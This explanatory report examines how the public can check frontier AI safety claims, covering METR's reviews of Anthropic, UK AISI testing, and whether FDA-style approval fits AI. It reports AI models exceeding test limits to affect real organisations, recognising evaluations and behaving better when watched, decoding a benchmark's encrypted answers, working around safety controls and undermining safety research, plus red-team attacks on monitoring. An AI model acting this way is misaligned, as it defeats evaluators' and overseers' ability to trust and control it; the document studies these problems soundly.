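The government's case for confidentiality is strongest for the emails. It says the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes, and after the Argus Leader ruling a company can protect such a list fairly easily. The government also has good reason to classify the benchmarks, since publishing a test can ruin it.

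The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the national security exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August the framework reportedly wasn't classified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may contain classified passages. Even so, the government says it cannot separate out a single releasable passage, and that claim would cover any deadlines or procedural steps. A judge can read the pages in private and decide whether the claim is plausible, but Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by early November.

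More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, as first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers because the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

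According to Allen, the framework covers only models whose code isn't public, so the complaint has less force for open-source developers. But a small company with a closed model has to guess at rules that its largest rivals have read. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Nobody has shown that the reviews have favoured anyone, but outsiders can't check without the criteria.

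### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Some developers also show confidential evidence to evaluators they have chosen. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published a redacted version of the August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

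*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that section. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept its conclusions.

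METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the risk is low only because models are limited, it will grow as they improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

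The review also compared the public report with the fuller internal one, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of what its models do inside the company was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove the examples, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But it could still have told readers in general terms that the withheld evidence was less favourable. METR's other work supports the concern about evasion. According to its list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities in March. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses.

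An earlier review shows how an evaluator can correct a company's summary. In May, METR (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February report had concluded about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and wording. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its review of the original alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

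### A speed-up of just under two

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. The company could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could check Anthropic's evidence but could not run new tests on them.

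METR could compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

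This distortion was much smaller than the one in the journal article on paroxetine. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but it left out uncertainty that mattered for the risk assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

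Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of their evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In the main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

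A reader with only the index could therefore conclude either that very little had changed or that progress had nearly tripled. METR had further evidence for a figure near two, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

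METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second team with the same data might have chosen a different number, as happened with Medtronic's bone protein. Only METR's team has published an assessment.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

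Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), while METR was still working on that assessment. The company said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The evaluators would see material that Anthropic considered too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, such as details of computing power and training, and would share their evidence and conclusions.

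OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact anything that was not already public |
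| Anthropic's new terms for METR | Roughly what an employee can see, for six people | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI's terms for its four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Under both sets of new terms, evaluators can publish unwelcome conclusions, but the company keeps some control over the evidence. Anthropic's promise of "narrow" redactions sounds stricter than OpenAI's rule, although much depends on how each company applies its terms. METR's access for the November assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the assessment isn't a clean test of them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

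METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is a small burden on a company and a great help to readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes the same kind of statement. It says that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything else important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore trust the pilot's published evidence more than the November assessment's.

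Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties that close might require a financial auditor to step aside.

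The ties have not made METR's published reviews flattering, though readers can't know whether more distant evaluators would have been harsher. Staffing may improve, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The lack of authority is harder to fix. If a company refuses to answer a question, METR can only report the refusal, whereas the FDA can keep the company's drug off the market.

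Wider access also creates security risks. In 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incident is a better reason to give evaluators secure company equipment than to limit what they may read.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has depended on developers' cooperation to test models before release. It publishes some of its findings, including its own mistakes. In August 2026 it reported an incident during a hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release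 models were off.

In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about one in nine and one in three. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. On 23 October Anthropic published its analysis of the model's actions, alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

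Outsiders learned about a dangerous behaviour, how often it had occurred and which flaw in the test had let it cause harm. They also got an account that the developer hadn't written.

In September the institute's access became less certain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on the 22nd. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British testers until American authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes a senior US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time that month.

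The American government can reasonably want the first look at a model that might find weaknesses in American computer networks. But the public learns less if the British tests come too late or never happen, because the British institute publishes some of its results, while the American framework has no public criteria. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test the ordinary version, but it needs the developer's help to test one without safeguards, as it did with Mythos 5.

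In November a House of Commons committee considered statutory access to models and independent verification in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (HC 689). A legal right of access would stop a developer from declining a British test. It might not help much when the US government has asked an American company to wait, because the company would have to disobey one of the two governments and has more to lose at home. A law on access would also need a rule on publication. The EU's AI Act has no such rule for the evidence that developers give the AI Office.

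## Where the drug model does not fit frontier AI

Even if the British institute had a legal right to test every new model, it could not keep a dangerous one off the market. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug. The best argument for regulating AI the same way is that companies produce far more evidence when they need permission to sell.

### What a veto does to the evidence

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, also examines this argument in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which defines approval regulation as compulsory testing linked to a regulator's veto. A regulator usually wants more proof than a company needs to convince itself, so the company runs more tests, in the way the regulator asks. The company also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need approval for its next drug.

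If a regulator can't block a product, the company can choose easy tests. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, the maker of the deadly sulfanilamide elixir checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous until doctors reported deaths.

Companies are also less diligent after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

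Fines are a weaker incentive than a ban on selling a company's main product. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that rich technology companies can treat fines as a budget item.

### Where the gate would go

Admirers of the FDA's veto disagree about what an AI regulator should be able to veto. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends an approval gate for general-purpose models themselves, because one flawed model can cause problems in every product built on it. It also recommends a separate gate for high-risk uses.

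AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, such as a program that reads X-rays, because evaluators can say what it is for and measure whether it works. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, so AI Now suggests borrowing from financial regulation for those models. Its recommendations are better suited to preventing discrimination or bad medical advice than weapons development, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask the general-purpose model directly. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

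*Certified Safe* would start oversight earlier, by requiring a company to get permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on requirements and an experiment to check each one. The company would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would decide whether the results met the requirements. This scheme is modeled more on aircraft certification than on drug approval.

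Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, and that governments could first learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. American drug law developed in this order, starting with the 1906 act, which gave the government no veto over most medicines. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen while governments are still learning.

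### The argument in 2026

In its 2024 report, AI Now considered approval before release a distant prospect in the United States. The idea has since gained prominent supporters. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for compulsory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

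*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

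Amodei's proposal goes beyond the FDA model in one way, by covering how companies use models while developing them. But it comes from the head of a company that the rules would govern. Responding to an earlier version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and asked whether the industry should police itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that costly approval could favour large companies, which now include Anthropic. Amodei's stake in the rules is a reason for Congress to write them itself, though it doesn't make his ideas wrong.

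Others reject approval altogether. In July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said the administration would not require formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Political control is a bigger worry for AI than for drugs because a president who wanted to punish a critic would have only a handful of companies to target.

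A weaker option is compulsory testing without a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises one such plan, under which the American testing centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so developers would have little reason to help the evaluators finish on time.

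Congress may soon have to decide whether to give a regulator a veto over AI models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have supported calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bipartisan House bill from July relies on audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Whether a veto would add much depends on whether the regulator could get evidence about an AI model that is as good as the evidence about a drug.

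### No agreed test to pass

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA know what the drug is for, and they can usually agree on what to measure and what to compare it with. Suzetrigine's trials, for example, measured pain over 48 hours and compared the drug with a placebo. The two sides may still argue about the analysis.

AI developers have few such conventions. In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial in which people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The trial had a comparison group, as a drug trial would, but no outside authority had set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A written plan is also only a substitute for a weapon, much as amyloid was a substitute for memory in the approval of aducanumab. Anthropic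 released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

The FDA also weighs a drug's harms against its benefits, usually for one disease. Doctors accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. A general-purpose model may help a chemist, a teacher and a criminal, and there is no common scale for weighing the resulting benefits and harms. AI Now would make developers prove benefits as well as safety, which is reasonable for a medical chatbot but very hard for the general-purpose model behind it.

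The agreed list of requirements in *Certified Safe* is a good partial answer. If a regulator set the tests and pass marks before seeing the results, a company could not choose the favourable ones afterwards, as happened in the article on paroxetine. But the requirements might still omit a danger that turned out to be important.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug's active ingredient doesn't change during a ten-month review, but developers may replace a frontier model within weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared in October, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

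An AI model on sale can also change without getting a new name. Carpenter and Ezell explain that developers and their customers can retrain a model slightly or connect it to new software, and either step may alter its risks. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes create a new product and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. The FDA, by contrast, can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

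Medical regulators have ways to handle products that change. Manufacturers update flu vaccines for new strains every year without repeating all the original trials. American law also lets the FDA approve some future changes to a medical device in advance, which is useful for devices that contain AI. An AI regulator could similarly allow small updates within agreed limits and require new tests when a developer greatly increases a model's training or gives it a new ability to act on its own.

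An AI review need not take ten months, because many AI tests run overnight, whereas a drug reviewer may have to wait for a company to run another trial. The rapid release of new models is also partly a business decision, and Amodei's proposed wait would slow one part of it by law. It would still be difficult to predict which small changes are harmless.

### Evidence that is itself dangerous

Unlike most drug data, a full record of an AI weapons test may be too dangerous to publish. The model itself is also hazardous. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it, whereas a thief could run or modify a stolen model.

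Keeping dangerous test records from the public is a smaller problem for approval than for public trust. The FDA already bases its decisions on confidential files, and an AI regulator could read the records in a secure room. The regulator would need staff with security clearances and better computer security than some evaluators have had.

Outsiders would still lose some of the checks that exposed errors about drugs. Researchers who reanalysed Study 329 found harms by reading individual case forms. A biologist outside the government might never get to read a model's answers in a weapons test, however good the reasons for asking. But developers can't use the risk of misuse to justify hiding everything, because the number of tests, the pass marks and who ran the tests would rarely help anyone build a weapon.

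### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may respond to signs that someone is testing it, whereas a drug acts the same way inside or outside a trial. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell could only cite concerns that training might encourage such responses, but researchers have since measured them.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher estimate 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

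Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this can happen. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the model also mentioned being in a test more often in its written reasoning. When the researchers varied how much awareness of the test the reasoning showed, covert actions became less common as awareness increased and more common as it decreased. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

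Anthropic reported a similar problem in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor, the model generated a remark that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was limiting what evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo had found no glaring misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. In March, Anthropic described two cases in which the same model, while searching the web to answer a hard question, worked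 out which published test the question came from, then found the encrypted answers and decoded them. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look both safer and more capable than it is.

Car regulators have also dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven, and European regulators later added road tests. AI developers can likewise examine records of real use, make their tests more realistic and study what happens inside the model. These methods should catch common misbehaviour, but they are less likely to catch something a model might do only once, when it had the chance to cause serious damage.

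If training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations, even if it has no human motives.

### Use before release

The FDA's veto is strongest at the point of sale, but an AI company can get much of a model's value without selling it, by using it to write code or design the next model. A rule that applied only to public release would not cover such use, and *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use first among the challenges for its scheme. Internal use can also affect outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, whereas a drug in a trial can usually harm only the people who take it.

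Drug regulation already does something somewhat similar. An American company must normally apply to the FDA and wait 30 days before first giving a new drug to a human volunteer, and the agency can stop the trial. AI regulators could require similar permission before a company trains a large model or uses it for important internal work. Amodei's November proposal would be a step toward this.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new rules, finds testing models before internal use more practical than banning AI that improves itself. But Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. If the company did both, the testing rule would add little to what developers already do.

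Inspectors would also have to find out about the internal use. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so a company can hardly run a large one in secret. An AI company can start using a model internally by giving employees access. Cloud providers can see that a customer is using enormous amounts of computing power, but some developers own their data centres, and heavy use alone doesn't reveal what a model is doing. Bank supervision may be a better guide here, because bank examiners watch institutions continuously. American agencies employed more than 60,000 of them in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

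The drug model also fits AI less well because AI models cross national borders more easily than drugs. An unapproved drug can't easily reach most American patients, because pharmacies won't stock it and insurers won't pay for it, but anyone can download an openly released foreign model. One country's approval system would still cover its own companies, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs.

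### Harms that nobody can count

Drug regulators can estimate the risk of liver damage because they know what it looks like and many patients have taken similar drugs. A simple formula gives a limit when a trial finds no cases at all. If nobody suffers a certain harm among n patients, the true rate is probably below

3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. A trial with 3,000 patients and no liver failures can therefore rule out a rate much above one in 1,000. Rarer harms often appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

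Suppose an AI developer runs a million varied conversations and finds no catastrophic behaviour. The formula gives an upper limit of three in a million. If people used the model a billion times a day, that limit would still allow 3,000 catastrophic responses daily. The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that real users resemble the sample, whereas a terrorist would keep trying unusual requests until one worked.

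For some dangers, nobody knows what to look for, so testers can imagine many disasters and still miss the one that happens. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators used before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Regulators approve some products without measuring how often the outcomes they want to prevent occur. The FDA can approve a smallpox treatment based on its effect in animals and safety tests in healthy people, because infecting volunteers would be unethical. Aircraft engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't demonstrate a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

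*Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American airlines as a reason to copy aviation's method of multiplying the failure rates of separate systems. But the calculation fails if the systems share a weakness. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. An AI company may have several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and searching for suspicious accounts. If one trick defeats all of them, multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk.

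### Where AI is easier to check

In other ways, AI evaluators have a much easier job than drug reviewers. Repeating a drug trial is slow and expensive, but anyone with an account can question a released model, and a university can repeat many published tests for the price of some computing time.

Evaluators can also run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one instruction each time. Drug researchers need large groups partly because no two patients are alike, but evaluators can compare identical copies of a model. For example, they could run Claude Mythos 5 more times in a closed network to measure more precisely how often it goes beyond the limits of the British institute's hacking test, without exposing anyone to harm.

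An AI regulator could check a company's result by repeating the test, while the FDA mostly recalculates results from a drug company's trial. The regulator would still need the developer's help for some tests, and others are expensive, especially those that compare groups of people working in a laboratory.

### Which problems a law could fix

Lawmakers could repair some of these mismatches with money and legal powers. Others would remain in any agency.

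| Difference from drugs | What money or law could repair | What comes from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Few agreed tests | Common tests, with pass marks fixed in advance | Nobody can list everything a general model might do |
| Frequent changes | Limits on updates, and waiting periods | Small changes can have unexpected effects |
| Hazardous details | Secure facilities and cleared reviewers | Some evidence can never be public |
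| Models that recognise tests | Access to model internals and records of use | Good behaviour in a test may not carry over |
| Use inside the company | Permission before training or internal use, with inspectors | A stolen model is easy to copy |
| Rare catastrophes | Incident reports and several layers of protection | Nobody can measure the rate beforehand |

The gap over internal use is the easiest to close, because it exists mainly where the law applies only after a model's public release. The most serious problems for an approval system are that models can recognize tests and that there are no counts of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. More reviewers would help, but they could not honestly certify a model as safe based on a test they didn't know how to interpret.

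Whether governments should wait for better tests is still an open question. The United States required proof of drug safety in 1938, ten years before a British trial of streptomycin helped establish the modern randomised trial. Carpenter and Ezell describe the FDA's standards and the science of testing as developing together. Giving a regulator a veto over AI models could likewise push companies to invest in better tests, especially if the regulator could refuse a model because existing tests were inconclusive.

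The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. A regulator that applied this strictly to catastrophic risks might approve no new frontier models, and the public would lose the benefits of those that were safe. If the regulator accepted weaker proof so that companies could keep releasing models, people might mistake its approval for the kind of assurance they get from a drug trial.

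## What an outsider can check from a public AI safety summary

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so anyone assessing a model's dangers usually has to start with the developer's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and contains claims for all five checks. The two names refer to one model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users and relaxes some of those safeguards. Anthropic released a newer version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

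### Five checks on one card

Readers can see some of the gaps in testing because the card lists them. Anthropic skipped its automated tests of AI research skills because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It retired a hacking benchmark called CyberGym for a similar reason, and plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. These reasons are sensible because a test that every model passes provides little information. But nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic ran other tests that it didn't mention.

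Comparing one system card with the next helps an outsider a little in judging whether a card is complete. Researchers at the Norwegian laboratory Simula did this for the previous model in their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material that had got into the training data, although it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google.

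A reader can check whether a summary is faithful when the card also contains the material it summarises. The executive summary says that testing by METR "produced findings consistent with" Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research is low. The card quotes METR at length much further on. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and that it had used a source it could not disclose. The summary is accurate, but someone who read only the summary might think METR had checked Anthropic's conclusion.

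Simula found a worse mismatch in the earlier card. It had a reassuring headline above British government testers' finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research.

Other claims in the September card summarise evidence that readers can't see. Many of Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up its research "have been redacted from the public version" of its risk report. The card says "We do not quote specific examples" when discussing the model's failings as a researcher. The executive summary says that the model worked around safety controls in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model), but doesn't give the number of completions monitored. That could mean fewer than ten cases if Anthropic monitored 100,000 completions, or almost a thousand if it monitored ten million.

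The card's simple arithmetic is correct. Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, which is 98 percent, as stated. On a public benchmark called ExploitBench, it succeeded in 222 of 410 runs, and the total matches five attempts at each of 41 software flaws in each of two test modes. An outsider would need the record of every attempt to recalculate the results, as researchers did with drug trials. These records matter most for another benchmark, ExploitGym, where the model under test also judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. A human expert could use the records to grade those attacks again.

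Outsiders can sometimes use a published number to calculate something new and debate the result. Anthropic says AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was worth as much as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic's and Kwa's claims could both be true, since researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. AI may also write wordier code, in which case each line would be worth less than Kwa assumed.

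Outsiders can easily run new tests of some claims. The card says the public version gave a harmless response to 99.53 percent of harmful requests in Anthropic's consumer app, and to 94.67 percent when testers used the model without the app's instructions. Other researchers can write their own harmful requests and compare the rates.

Repeating the hacking tests is much harder. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a university that ran ExploitBench on Fable would mostly be testing Opus. To repeat the tests, it would need Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and Anthropic controls access to that. Simula found the same obstacle in the earlier card, where several of the strongest results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

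The card's most important judgement about biology and chemistry is that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Much of the evidence for this is expert opinion. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. Readers may reasonably think that so few experts, disagreeing so widely, can't settle the question, but they can't show that Anthropic broke its own rule, because the card doesn't say what expert rating would have crossed the threshold.

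In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about the next card but agrees with its decision on biology. Mowshowitz rejects the card's decision on automated research. For that decision, Anthropic did name a number, a factor of two, and METR had just estimated about 1.9.

### One attempt or ten

An invented example shows how a summary can be true and still leave out the number that matters. Suppose a company reports that its model succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

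1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent. Now suppose the company's rule is to hold back any model that is more likely than not to succeed. The model passes if the rule means one attempt and fails if it means ten. Both figures are true, and only the file shows which one the company used for its decision.

The file would also show whether the attempts were independent. Perhaps the test consisted of ten tasks, and the model always succeeded at one and never at the other nine. The average would still be 10 percent, but retrying would never help. The risk also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. A hacker sees at once whether an attack has worked and can keep going until one does, but someone who has to grow a virus to find out may get only a few tries.

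The Anthropic card contains a real example. In a test of skill at predicting and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, and Anthropic compared it with 57 people who had taken the test. One attempt beat the best person at prediction. But Anthropic's higher benchmark requires the average of the eight to beat the best person, and on prediction Anthropic reports only that the model passed the lower benchmark and the 90th percentile of the human scores. The average is a fair guide to what one run will produce, but it is less useful for judging the danger from a user who can run the model eight times and has some way to pick the best result. Anthropic does state which figure it used, so readers can object to the choice.

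### Registering tests and listing redactions

With advance registration, a developer gives an outside body a list of its planned tests before running them. Anyone who later compares the list with the results can spot a missing test. The EU's notification rule for food and pesticide studies works this way. But the comparison can only reveal missing results for tests on the list. AI tests are often so cheap that a developer could run one privately first and register it only if it liked the result.

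The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a weaker version of this. Companies that sign must set out in a framework which risks they will accept and when during development they will run lighter tests. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that. If they change the framework, they must record how and why. This makes it harder to change the pass mark after a bad result. But the framework is a high-level description that does not list every test, and a company may already have most of its results two weeks before release.

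Readers can use an index of redactions to see what kind of material is missing and why. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe what they remove from their public reports, and the White House supplied an index when it withheld its 30 records on AI testing. Readers can't tell from an index alone whether the reasons are good, but someone who has seen the full text can check them.

An index of redactions also misses evidence that the company left out of the document entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February risk report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. Yet the risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. The index for such a report could be blank even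 if most of the evidence was private. A better index would also list the unpublished evidence behind each conclusion.

### A review in the regulator's own words

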